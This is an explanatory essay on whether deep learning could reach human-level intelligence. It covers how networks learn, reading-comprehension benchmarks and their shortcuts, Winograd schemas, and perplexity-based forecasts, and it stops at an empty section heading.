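# Deep learning as a route to human-level intelligence, and the argument that pattern learning is not understanding

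## The dispute in 2016 and the terms it turned on

In deep learning, engineers train neural networks of many layers on data, adjusting the strengths of the connections until the errors become small. Between 2012 and 2016 the method overtook its rivals in recognising images and speech, and in March 2016 a program that used it beat one of the world's best Go players. Some researchers thought that such networks, with foreseeable improvements, could reach human-level intelligence within about a decade and go far beyond it soon afterwards. Others replied that the networks only picked up statistical patterns, and that human understanding would require something more.

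### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The most popular function in 2016 left positive sums unchanged and turned negative ones into zero. When the input is a photograph, the bottom layer holds the pixel values and the top layer gives a score for each possible label. The weights are not set by hand, and a typical system has hundreds of millions of them, according to a review in *Nature* by three pioneers of the field (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015).

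In supervised learning, the most common form of training, every example comes with its right answer. The network produces an output, a formula measures how far it is from the right answer, and the training algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation finds that direction for each weight by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output backwards.

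A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output is enough to show the procedure. Suppose the input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so the hidden unit has the value 1. The second weight is 1.5, so the output is 1.5. The right answer is 2.5. If the error is half the square of the difference, it is 0.5.

The calculation works backwards from the output, which is too low by 1, so a tiny rise in the output cuts the error at a rate of 1. The second weight multiplies a hidden value of 1, so its rate is 1 × 1 = 1. The first weight multiplies the input of 2, and the result is then multiplied by the second weight of 1.5, so the first weight's rate is 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3. With a step size of 0.1, the second weight rises by 0.1 to 1.6 and the first by 0.3 to 0.8. The same input now yields 2 × 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.56, and the error has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.002. The output is now slightly too high,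 which later steps would correct.

Real training repeats this on small batches of examples, adjusting all the weights at once, until the average error stops falling. Engineers then measure performance on a test set of examples that weren't used in training. The training procedure, rather than the engineers, determines what the intermediate layers respond to. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer of an image network typically detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and the third may combine these into parts of familiar objects.

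In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, such as points in a game, rather than from correct answers. It tries actions, and training makes those that lead to more reward over time more likely. One version, deep Q-learning, trains a network to estimate the total future reward from each available action, and the program usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

Next-word prediction needs no human labels, because the text supplies the answers. The network reads some words and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The error is small if the actual next word had a high probability. Earlier systems made these predictions by counting how often short sequences of words occurred. They treated each word as an isolated token, so nothing learned about one word carried over to another. A neural language model converts each word into a list of numbers,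 and training moves the lists for words with similar uses closer together. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a network trained on news stories, in which "Tuesday" ended up close to "Wednesday" and "Sweden" close to "Norway". The large language models of the 2020s start with the same objective but train on vastly more text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models* that developers then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and to work through problems before answering.

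### What the networks had achieved by 2016

The standard contest in image recognition was ImageNet, in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual score counted an error only if the right label was missing from a system's five best guesses. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, against 6.66% for the previous year's winner and a reported 5.1% for people. The margin over people was 0.16 percentage points on one labelling task, but the best systems had made about three times as many errors three years before.

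The results in games were more striking to outsiders. A deep Q-learning network learned 49 Atari video games from only the screen pixels and the score, and it reached human level or better on 29 of them. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) points out that the engineers had to train it afresh for each game. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, combined networks with a search through possible continuations of a Go game. Its networks trained first on 28.4 million positions from human games and then on 30 million games it played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), called the win a major milestone for artificial intelligence.

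### Two readings of the same results

Human-level AI is a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. After the match, Google wrote in *What we learned in Seoul with AlphaGo* that the field was "still a long way" from a machine that could flexibly learn to do all such tasks, an ability it called the hallmark of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has since become the more common name for human-level AI, though definitions vary by author. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence, a further step, as an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, so it was neither human-level AI nor a superintelligence.

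The case for expecting human-level AI soon started from how neural networks improve. They find their own features, so they need little engineering by hand, and LeCun and colleagues expected them to benefit directly from every increase in computing power and data. The case also reflected an old division in the field, which Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe in their 2021 lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*. The logic-inspired tradition held that the essence of intelligence was step-by-step reasoning with hand-written rules, while the brain-inspired tradition held that it was learning representations from data. If the brain-inspired tradition was right, the successes in vision and games were early results of a general method, and language and reasoning would follow. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (Shakirov, 2016) drew the boldest conclusion, that human-level AI was reasonably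 likely within 5 to 10 years. It added that superintelligence might follow quickly, since a machine can be copied instantly while a person takes years to teach. It also described AlphaGo as a powerful AGI "in its own very simple world" of board and stones, and suggested that better reinforcement learning might extend it to the real world. Few specialists were so definite, and their estimates ranged from the 2020s to centuries away.

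Lake and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same program. A good Go player can adapt at once to a larger board, a board with holes in it, or a version in which the player who captures a stone loses. Programmers would have had to rebuild and retrain AlphaGo for many such changes, and the four cognitive scientists took this as a sign that "it does not understand the game as humans do". They drew a general distinction "between pattern recognition and model-building, between prediction and explanation". A pattern recogniser finds regularities in data and uses them to classify or predict. A model-builder works out how some part of the world operates, and can then explain what happened, imagine what might have happened instead, and plan for new goals. They thought people built models from infancy, which would explain why a person picks up the Atari game Frostbite in minutes when the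 network needed hundreds of hours. Other critics, including the psychologist Gary Marcus, had been making related complaints about neural networks since the 1990s.

Lake and colleagues took a milder position than the slogan "mere pattern matching" suggests. They wanted to build on neural networks, accepted that such networks could in principle hold models of the world, and expected future ones to look very different. They criticized the systems of the day, most of which had learned to label inputs or choose moves directly.

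### Three senses of "understanding"

Much of the argument since then has depended on the word "understanding", which has no agreed definition. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), help to separate its uses by asking which of two programs understands falling better. Both report how far a dropped object has fallen after a given number of seconds. One looks up the answer in a table of past measurements. The other calculates it from Newton's formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a particular test, the table scores 83% and the formula 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance.

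A system has behavioural understanding to the extent that it can use what it has been told, including in unfamiliar cases. The table scores higher on the test. But if it has entries only for whole seconds, it has no answer for two and a half seconds, while the formula gives about 31 metres. A high score on familiar questions may reflect only a large table, so serious behavioural tests use cases that the system cannot have stored.

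A system has model-based understanding of something if it holds an internal model of that thing and uses it. Only the formula meets this standard, whatever the scores, because it represents how distance depends on time. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) specifies that the internal model must track real regularities, have a stable connection to the thing it models, and support reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often understand by this standard, though in a fragmented way that falls short of the scientific ideal.

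A system has semantic understanding if its words mean something to the system itself. Neither program has ever encountered a stone or a well, and having the right formula does not obviously give its words meaning. Philosophers disagree about what would. Some think a word needs the right history, one that connects it to the things it names, perhaps through the people who wrote the training text. Others think the system needs conscious experience. John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment is about this sense of understanding. In it, a person who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book. The answers are perfect, but Searle claims that nobody in the room understands them.

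Evidence for one of these senses does not settle whether the others apply. The table and the formula can agree on every question in a test, so right answers do not establish that there is an internal model. A student may remember Newton's law and misapply it in every exercise, so an internal model does not guarantee the correct behaviour. A small child who has dropped plenty of stones knows what "stone" means but cannot predict how far one will fall in two seconds. The senses are still related, because success on unfamiliar cases is a good reason to suspect an internal model. Chen and colleagues insist only that such evidence is indirect.

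Distinguishing the senses of "understanding" narrows some recent disagreements. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that studies of the models' inner workings make it increasingly hard to see the models as mere imitators. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that the models have human-like understanding, meaning the embodied, experienced kind. But it accepts that they have rich internal representations and can use information appropriately across tasks, so both works can be right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts strong evidence that the models represent aspects of the world. It notes that under some theories their words would still lack meaning, because the representations came from predicting text and not from acting in the world or taking part in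 social life.

The two positions of 2016 also overlap less than they seem to. Shakirov's forecast was about behaviour, namely that machines would converse sensibly, reason and do science. An objection about semantic understanding does not count against that forecast, since a system might do all these things without its words meaning anything to it. Lake and colleagues wrote about model-based understanding, and said that their article had little bearing on AI that was not meant to resemble human thought. Both sides would therefore be correct if a machine reached human level by a route quite unlike the human one.

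They did disagree about whether more of the same training would produce the missing models of the world. Lake and colleagues doubted the hope that enough data, sufficiently rich tasks and enough computing power would do it. They reasoned that evolution had built such models into brains by trying out different structures over millions of years, whereas backpropagation only adjusts the weights inside a structure that engineers have already chosen. Even unlimited data might not make up for that difference. Ten years later, in *Language Is Not All You Need*, their co-author Tenenbaum (2026) still disputes the same hope, now a commercial bet that superhuman AI could emerge from learning the patterns of language at sufficient scale.

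## How neural networks answered questions, and whether they read the text

Reading was an obvious test of whether networks that learned patterns could also understand. In an interview with Knight (2016), *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Yoshua Bengio said a machine would understand language when people could give it a paragraph, ask it any question about the contents and get a reasonable answer, as they would from a person. This is a behavioural standard, and Bengio thought the field was still far from meeting it. But several groups had already built networks that answered some questions about short passages, and by late 2018 such networks outscored people on the best-known reading test. The argument then moved to how the networks got their answers.

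### From passage to answer

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) described one of the simplest designs. The network turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds up the vectors in a sentence to represent the whole sentence. Plain addition would lose the order of the words, so the network first scales each word's vector according to its position. It also adds a vector that marks how recent the sentence is, since a story may put Sam in the kitchen and later in the bedroom.

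Each sentence gets both a matching vector, m, and a content vector, c. The network compares the matching vector with the question, while the content vector holds what the sentence contributes if it turns out to be relevant. The question gets a vector of its own, u. To score sentence number i, the network multiplies u and mᵢ number by number and adds up the products, which gives u·mᵢ. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

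pᵢ = exp(u·mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·mⱼ)

Researchers call this step attention. The network multiplies each content vector by its sentence's weight and adds up the results, o = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ, so a sentence with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. It then adds o to u. The sum can serve as a new question for another pass over the sentences. After the last pass, one more layer turns the sum into a probability for every word in the vocabulary, and the most probable word is the answer. The designers wrote only this procedure. Backpropagation set the numbers in the vectors, using example stories with questions and answers.

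*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) includes a story that shows why one pass over the text may not be enough. In the story, John is in the playground, John picked up the football, and Bob went to the kitchen. Answering "Where is the football?" requires combining the first two sentences, because no single sentence contains the answer.

Suppose each vector has three numbers, which stand for the football, John's location and Bob's location. The numbers here are invented, and those in a real network rarely have such clear meanings. The question becomes the vector u = (2, 0, 0).

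| Sentence | Matching vector | Weight, first pass | Weight, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is in the playground. | (0, 2, 0) | 2% | 96% |
| John picked up the football. | (2, 0, 0) | 96% | 2% |
| Bob went to the kitchen. | (0, 0, 2) | 2% | 2% |

On the first pass, the sentence about picking up the football scores 2 × 2 = 4, and the other two score 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, that sentence gets 54.6/56.6 of the weight, or 96%. Suppose its content vector is (−2, 2, 0) and the other two are zero. Adding this vector to the question changes it from a question about the football to one about John's whereabouts. The weighted sum is (−1.93, 1.93, 0), and adding it to the question gives (0.07, 1.93, 0).

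With this new question, the sentence about the playground scores 3.86, the one about the football 0.14 and the one about Bob 0. The playground sentence now gets 96% of the weight. On this pass the content vectors represent places, so the weighted sum is nearly all "playground" with a little "kitchen", and the network outputs "playground".

On stories that required two facts, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that a second pass cut the error rate from 62% to 15.6%. Nobody had given the network a rule that a carried object moves with its carrier, but it had learned vectors that had the same effect, at least for stories of this kind.

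### Memory networks and their toy world

The story about the football comes from bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that Weston and colleagues generated with a small simulation, much like an old text adventure game. Other tasks require counting, simple deduction or finding a route between rooms. The vocabulary has only about 150 words, and a typical story world contains four people, six places and three objects. Weston and colleagues hoped that such narrow tasks would make failures easy to diagnose. They regarded good results on all 20 as a prerequisite for fully understanding text, but did not claim that such results would prove it.

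Weston's original memory network came a little earlier. *Working Memory Networks* (2018) describes its four components: one turned the input into vectors, another updated the memory, a third used the memories to form an output, and the last produced the response. The network selected the best-matching sentence outright. Backpropagation cannot work through this all-or-nothing choice, so people had to mark the relevant sentences in every training example. The soft weights in the formula above removed this need but made the network somewhat less accurate. With 1,000 training problems per task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues got an average error of 12.6%, against 6.7% for a network trained with the marks. With 10,000 problems, the errors were closer, at 4.2% and 3.2%.

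*Ask Me Anything* (Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues, 2015) described the dynamic memory network, which read text word by word using a recurrent network that carried a running summary from each word to the next. This made it usable for other tasks, such as judging whether a film review was favourable, though the team trained it separately for each one. It averaged 93.6% accuracy on bAbI, compared with 93.3% for Weston's network. Both did badly at finding routes, where the dynamic memory network scored 34.5% and Weston's scored 36%.

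In *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering*, Xiong, Merity and Socher (2016) then trained this design without the marked sentences and applied it to pictures. Their network compares each fact's vector with those of the question and the memory so far, using both multiplication and subtraction. A small network turns these comparisons into a score, and the same exponential formula turns the scores into weights. For a picture, an image-recognition network first produces a vector for each cell of a 14 × 14 grid. The question-answering network then treats each of the 196 cells as a sentence.

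### Watson's search and scoring

IBM's Watson, the most famous question-answering machine of the time, worked differently. It beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and *Building Watson* (Ferrucci and colleagues, 2010) had already explained its design. Watson first worked out what type of answer the clue called for, such as a person or a city. It then searched a large store of encyclopedias, dictionaries and news articles for candidate answers, and listed many of them. More than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence for each candidate. One might check whether the dates agreed, another how well the wording of the clue matched a passage that mentioned the candidate. A statistical model, fitted to old clues with known answers, combined the ratings into a confidence score, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if the score was high enough.

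Engineers had designed Watson's stages and most of its scoring programs by hand, and training mainly determined how much each score counted. In a memory network, training shapes everything from the word vectors to the answer. Shakirov saw memory networks as a significant step towards a Watson made entirely of trained networks. This would have made no difference to Searle, who denied that Watson understood the meaning of its questions, however well it scored.

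### The scores of 2016

bAbI was too artificial to say much about ordinary text. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, offered a more realistic test, with 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid workers wrote the questions, and every answer was a stretch of words from the paragraph. A network for this test typically scored each position in the paragraph as a possible start and a possible end of the answer.

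The usual measure, F1, gives credit for partial overlap. If the right answer is "property damage" and a system picks out only "damage", all of its words are right (1) but it has found only half of the answer (0.5). F1 is the harmonic mean of these two proportions, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored 51.0% with a simple statistical model and put human performance at 86.8%. An early neural network reached 70.3%.

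Networks closed this gap in about two years. According to the AI Index (2021), they passed a revised human score of 91.2% in September 2018. A harder version of SQuAD added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraphs did not answer, so systems also had to recognise when to abstain. Networks passed the human score on this version in ten months.

The human score on SQuAD was a poor standard for comparison, though. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the workers who supplied it were paid $9 an hour and advised to answer five questions in two minutes. The researchers then compared one worker's answers with those of the others, so a worker who highlighted a slightly longer phrase lost points without having misread anything. A model beat the human score if it agreed with the workers' choice of phrase more often than they agreed with one another.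 *NewsQA* (2016) measured human performance on the same questions by another method and got 80.7%.

SQuAD also covered only part of Bengio's criterion, because it left out every question whose answer was not a phrase in the text. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made this point in *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* (2019), a chapter of their book *Rebooting AI*. They took a scene from a children's novel in which a boy asks a Mr. Thompson whether he has lost a wallet, and Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket. Readers can tell that he did not know the wallet was gone until the boy spoke, although the text never says so. In November 2018 Marcus and Davis tried four easier questions about the scene on a leading system, which got two right. It wrongly answered that Mr. Thompson had found the wallet. Today's chatbots handle such questions easily, but this scene and its answers have been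 in print for years, so a new story would be a fairer test.

The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence ran a contest in which computer programs answered multiple-choice science questions for eighth-graders, who are about 13. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) reports that 780 teams took part and that the best score was 59.31%. Guessing would score 25%, and an ordinary text search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%.

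The winning program relied mainly on better searching. Its author, Chaim Linhart, estimated that search results alone would have scored up to 55%. Much of the rest of its score came from features such as the length of the answers and whether one of them was "none of the above", which have nothing to do with science and helped only because people who write exams have habits. All three prize-winners thought that scores of 80% or more would require deeper reasoning about meaning. The institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, similarly told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that machines would have to be able to reason before they came anywhere near human-level intelligence.

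Shakirov expected memory networks to help raise the 60% much closer to 100%. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), Clark, Etzioni and colleagues reported a system that correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade exam. These weren't the contest's questions, and the improvement came largely from language models trained on large amounts of text. Still, Shakirov had been right about the direction, and the prize-winners had been wrong if they meant that explicit scientific reasoning was necessary.

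### Looking for shortcuts

A shortcut is a surface pattern in a test that lets a program answer correctly without the ability the designers wanted to measure. SQuAD had many. One question is "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?", and the paragraph contains the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." A program can answer this by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and picking out whoever comes before the verb. Other questions were harder, but Rajpurkar and colleagues found that only 13.6% of a sample required a reader to combine sentences.

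In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) devised a way to expose this kind of matching. They ended a paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. In one example, the paragraph said that the quarterback John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question was which quarterback was 38 in that game. The added sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A leading system changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

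A program produced such sentences in bulk. It replaced names, numbers and descriptive words in the question with similar or opposite ones, made up a false answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Paid workers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. Jia and Liang tried up to five such sentences on each question and counted the worst result. The average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

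Jia and Liang ran the same test on people, whose score fell from 92.6% to 79.5%. Most of that drop came from the way the test was scored. When five groups of people answer a question and only the worst answer counts, ordinary slips lower the score even if nobody is fooled. When a single randomly chosen sentence was added instead, the human score fell by only 3.4 points, while the systems lost nearly 29 points on average. When the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the four systems studied most closely chose words from that sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

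These failures show that the systems had not learned to tell a sentence that answers a question from one that merely resembles it. They do not show that the systems only matched words, since the systems still answered many questions correctly even in the worst case, where they scored 36.4%. But the weakness was hard to train away. Jia and Liang retrained one system on paragraphs with distracting sentences, and its score on the test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the extra sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system scored 39.2%, hardly better than the original system's 34.3%. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers used in training, such as "Jeff Dean".

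Another check is to remove information that a reader needs. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, made corrupted copies of five reading tests. Some copies paired each passage with a random question, and others replaced the passage with gibberish that had the possible answers scattered through it. A network that still did well on these copies could not have been reading in any normal sense.

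bAbI came out badly. With random questions, a memory network still got more than half of the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks. Half is no feat on the yes-or-no tasks, where guessing does as well. But on the task that required three facts, the network scored 60% with random questions and 39% with the proper ones. In a test based on children's books, where the network had to supply a missing word, it did slightly better on verbs and prepositions when the story was gibberish. High scores on these tests had therefore been poor evidence of reading, even for the memory networks built with such tests in mind.

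When Kaushik and Lipton ran the same tests on SQuAD, a strong network scored 79.1% with the data intact, 14.8% with random questions and 4.0% with gibberish passages. They called SQuAD unusually carefully designed. Their result is compatible with Jia and Liang's, because a network that matches the question's words against the passage needs both. The shortcut in SQuAD was that a network could match the two loosely and still answer correctly.

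### The Winograd schemas

In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a test that was supposed to leave no shortcuts to the right answer. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gives the example of a trophy that won't go into a suitcase "because it's too big". The reader has to say what "it" refers to. If "big" is changed to "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The test is named after Terry Winograd, who used a similar pair of sentences in a 1972 thesis.

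The sentences come in pairs, so a program that always picks the first noun, or the nearest one, will be right for one and wrong for the other, and can't beat guessing. The test's creators also excluded sentences that a program could resolve through simple word associations. They rejected one about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They called the test "Google-proof" because they thought access to a large body of text would hardly help. To answer, a machine would have to work out what was going on, which was what they meant by thinking.

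The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in July 2016. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz describe it in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*. The first round used 60 sentences with ambiguous pronouns, mostly from published books and without the paired design. The best of the six systems scored 48.33%, or 58.33% after the organisers corrected faulty punctuation in the input. None qualified for the second round, which would have used real schemas, so that round never took place. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* reports that the same organisers had tested a larger set of these problems and schemas on 21 people, who gave the intended answer 91% of the time.

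Three years later, language models had beaten the test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that scores on a standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The successful models had first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, which helped, and then on pronoun problems.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include Marcus and two of the test's creators, Davis and Morgenstern, conclude that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, let alone intelligence. They wrote this after machines had passed the test, but others had raised the objection long before. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would only produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for one narrow kind of sentence. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the creators whether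 a pass would convince them that a system was intelligent.

The schemas also had technical flaws. Nobody could say exactly which word associations counted as too simple, or which collection of text to check them against. A model trained on billions of words can pick up associations that no test designer would notice. It may also have learned that big things do not fit into small ones, which is the knowledge the schemas were meant to test. Either would explain a score of 90%. The score does refute the creators' claim that statistics drawn from text could not plausibly flip the answer when one word changed.

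### Irrelevant and altered details in later models

By the 2020s, general language models had replaced the specialised readers, and researchers used the same methods to test their arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 word problems from a popular school-level test and made many versions of each with new names and numbers. Scores usually fell when only the numbers changed, although the problems required the same reasoning. They fell much further when the team added a remark that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer.

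In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The largest drop in accuracy in this part of the study was about 65 percentage points, while OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested, lost about 17.

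People make this mistake too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 young schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked for the captain's age. Seventy-six calculated an age from the two numbers. They surely knew that a captain's age does not depend on livestock, but school problems nearly always supply numbers for a reason, and combining them had worked before. Their failure shows which strategy they used on that occasion, but it does not show that they could not reason about ages. Similarly, when a model is asked for the total number of kiwis and wrongly subtracts the small ones, that error alone does not show that it cannot reason.

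A bad habit is easier to correct than a missing ability. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of a problem, all without the irrelevant remark, and then the version that contained it. Most did little better than before, even though the examples showed the correct steps. This is stronger evidence of a real limitation than the original drop in accuracy. The study did not give people the same problems, however, so it doesn't show how far the models fell short of a typical adult.

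Models trained to reason at length before they answer have done better on such tests, but their scores still fall when familiar problems are altered. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 279 hard competition problems so that the usual method failed. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the altered problems, and a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 scored about 13 points lower. Some of the errors came from applying the familiar method where it no longer worked, much as Jia and Liang's retrained system kept ignoring the last sentence after the distraction had moved.

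In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) also tested irrelevant sentences. They searched for remarks that misled a cheaper model on mathematical problems, then added them to problems given to DeepSeek's R1, a leading reasoning model of early 2025. One remark was that cats sleep for most of their lives. Together, the remarks more than tripled the chance of a wrong answer. R1 still solved most of the problems, because its error rate had been low to begin with, and newer models have since overtaken it. But this error is harder to excuse than the one about the kiwis, because a remark about cats does not even resemble a step in the calculation. A person who understood the problem would have little reason to make this mistake.

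## Forecasting human-level AI from falling prediction error

Shakirov's forecast of human-level AI within 5 to 10 years relied mainly on perplexity, which measures how badly a network predicts the next word of a text. Perplexity had been falling fast, and Shakirov argued that no network could get it low enough without becoming coherent and acquiring common sense. Shakirov also used the anatomy of the brain and the price of hardware to suggest that the rest of human intelligence would not take much longer.

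### What perplexity measures

Researchers take a text that the network did not see in training and note the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. If there are n words, and pᵢ is the probability the network gave to word number i after seeing the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

The average inside the brackets, −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ, is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Training reduces this loss, so perplexity is a more readable form of the training objective.

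Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate perplexity with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a network gives "really" a probability of 10% after "I", "like" 50% after "I really", and "chocolate" 2% after "I really like" (the percentages are invented). The negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91. Their average is 2.30, so the perplexity is exp(2.30), or 10. On average, the network was as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. If more training raises "chocolate" to 16% and changes nothing else, perplexity falls to 5. A perfect predictor would score 1, but real texts are never that predictable.

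### Shakirov's extrapolation

The main evidence came from two studies that Google researchers released in February 2016. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* tested recurrent networks of various sizes on shuffled news sentences, and *Contextual LSTM Models for Large Scale NLP Tasks* did the same on Wikipedia articles. Shakirov compared their results by the number of hidden units, which carry the running summary of the text.

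| Hidden units | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | Perplexity on shuffled news sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 38 | – |
| 512 | – | 54 |
| 1,024 | 27 | – |
| 2,048 | – | 44 |
| 8,192 | – | 30 |

Averaging the predictions of several networks brought the news score down to 24.2. Shakirov predicted that a network with 4,096 hidden units might score below 20 on Wikipedia, and one with 8,192 below 15. Several such networks together, trained on 10 billion words instead of 1.5 billion, might score "well below 10".

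The Wikipedia figures support part of this. Going from 256 to 1,024 units cut perplexity by 29%. If each further quadrupling cut it by the same proportion, perplexity would be about 19 at 4,096 units and about 16 at 8,192, close to what Shakirov expected. But this trend is based on only two points, and the step from 15 to "well below 10" was a guess about what more data and more networks would add.

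For the human level, Shakirov used an experiment that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1951. Shannon had people guess the next letter of a passage until they got it right, and counted the guesses. The counts show how a person ranks the letters but not how likely the person thinks each one is, so Shannon could only calculate bounds on the uncertainty. He put it between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. The lower bound was 0.648 before rounding. An average English word has 4.5 letters plus a space, or 5.5 characters, so the lower bound for a word is 0.648 × 5.5 = 3.56 bits. That corresponds to a perplexity of 2^3.56, or about 11.8. Networks with perplexities between 24 and 30 therefore seemed close to the human level.

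Shakirov's last step connected perplexity with intelligence. A network that contradicts itself or produces nonsense must be giving too much probability to inappropriate words, so its perplexity can still fall. He concluded that once perplexity was low enough, chatbots would write coherent stories, answer with common sense and reason consistently. He thought it "quite probable" that this would happen in 2016.

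### Why low perplexity need not bring common sense

The last step is correct in the limit. The loss reaches its minimum only when the network's probabilities match the true ones, and a network with the right probability for every continuation would ramble no more than people do. But no real network reaches that minimum, and the argument provides no way to tell which errors remain as the loss falls.

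Suppose that one word in 200 depends on a piece of reasoning, like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, and that a network which cannot do the reasoning gives the right word a probability of 50% when it should give nearly 100%. This raises its loss by ln 2 = 0.69 on that word, but by only 0.0035 on average over all 200. Learning to reason would reduce its perplexity from 10 to about 9.97, while a fall from 27 to 10 could come largely from better grammar, names and stock phrases.

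A lower perplexity does not guarantee more right answers. Suppose two models answer a series of two-way questions. The first is right 90% of the time, and assigns the right answer a probability of 99.9% when it is right and 0.1% when it is wrong. The second is right only 80% of the time, but assigns the right answer a probability of 90% when it is right and 40% when it is wrong. The first model has a perplexity of 2.0 and the second has 1.3, because the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) works out when this happens. A model that becomes more confident must also become sufficiently more accurate, or the other model will have the lower perplexity.

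The scores are also hard to compare. Shakirov's list of the best scores ranged from 8 for conversations at a computer helpdesk to 62 for the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. By the standard of 11.8, the helpdesk network was already better than any human, although it had only learned to predict a narrow and repetitive kind of conversation. Perplexity depends on how predictable the text is and on how much of it the network can see. The shuffled news sentences, for instance, came without the sentences before them. Perplexity also depends on the vocabulary, as *Perplexity of a probability distribution* points out. If all rare words count as a single "unknown" word, the network gets credit for predicting "unknown" instead of the actual word. So the scores of 27 with 1,024 units in one study and 30 with 8,192 in the other don't show which network was better.

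Shannon's bound was the least reliable part of the forecast. The same calculation with his upper bound of 1.3 bits gives a perplexity of 142, so the human score could lie anywhere between about 12 and 142. If it is near the top of that range, the networks of 2016 had already beaten people. Shakirov acknowledged that the real human figure might be much higher than 11.8. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had people and models predict the same text. People did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which was nowhere near human level at reasoning. People evidently don't need to be good at guessing exact words to think, so matching them at it is no sign that a machine can think as well as they do.

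### The brain and the budget

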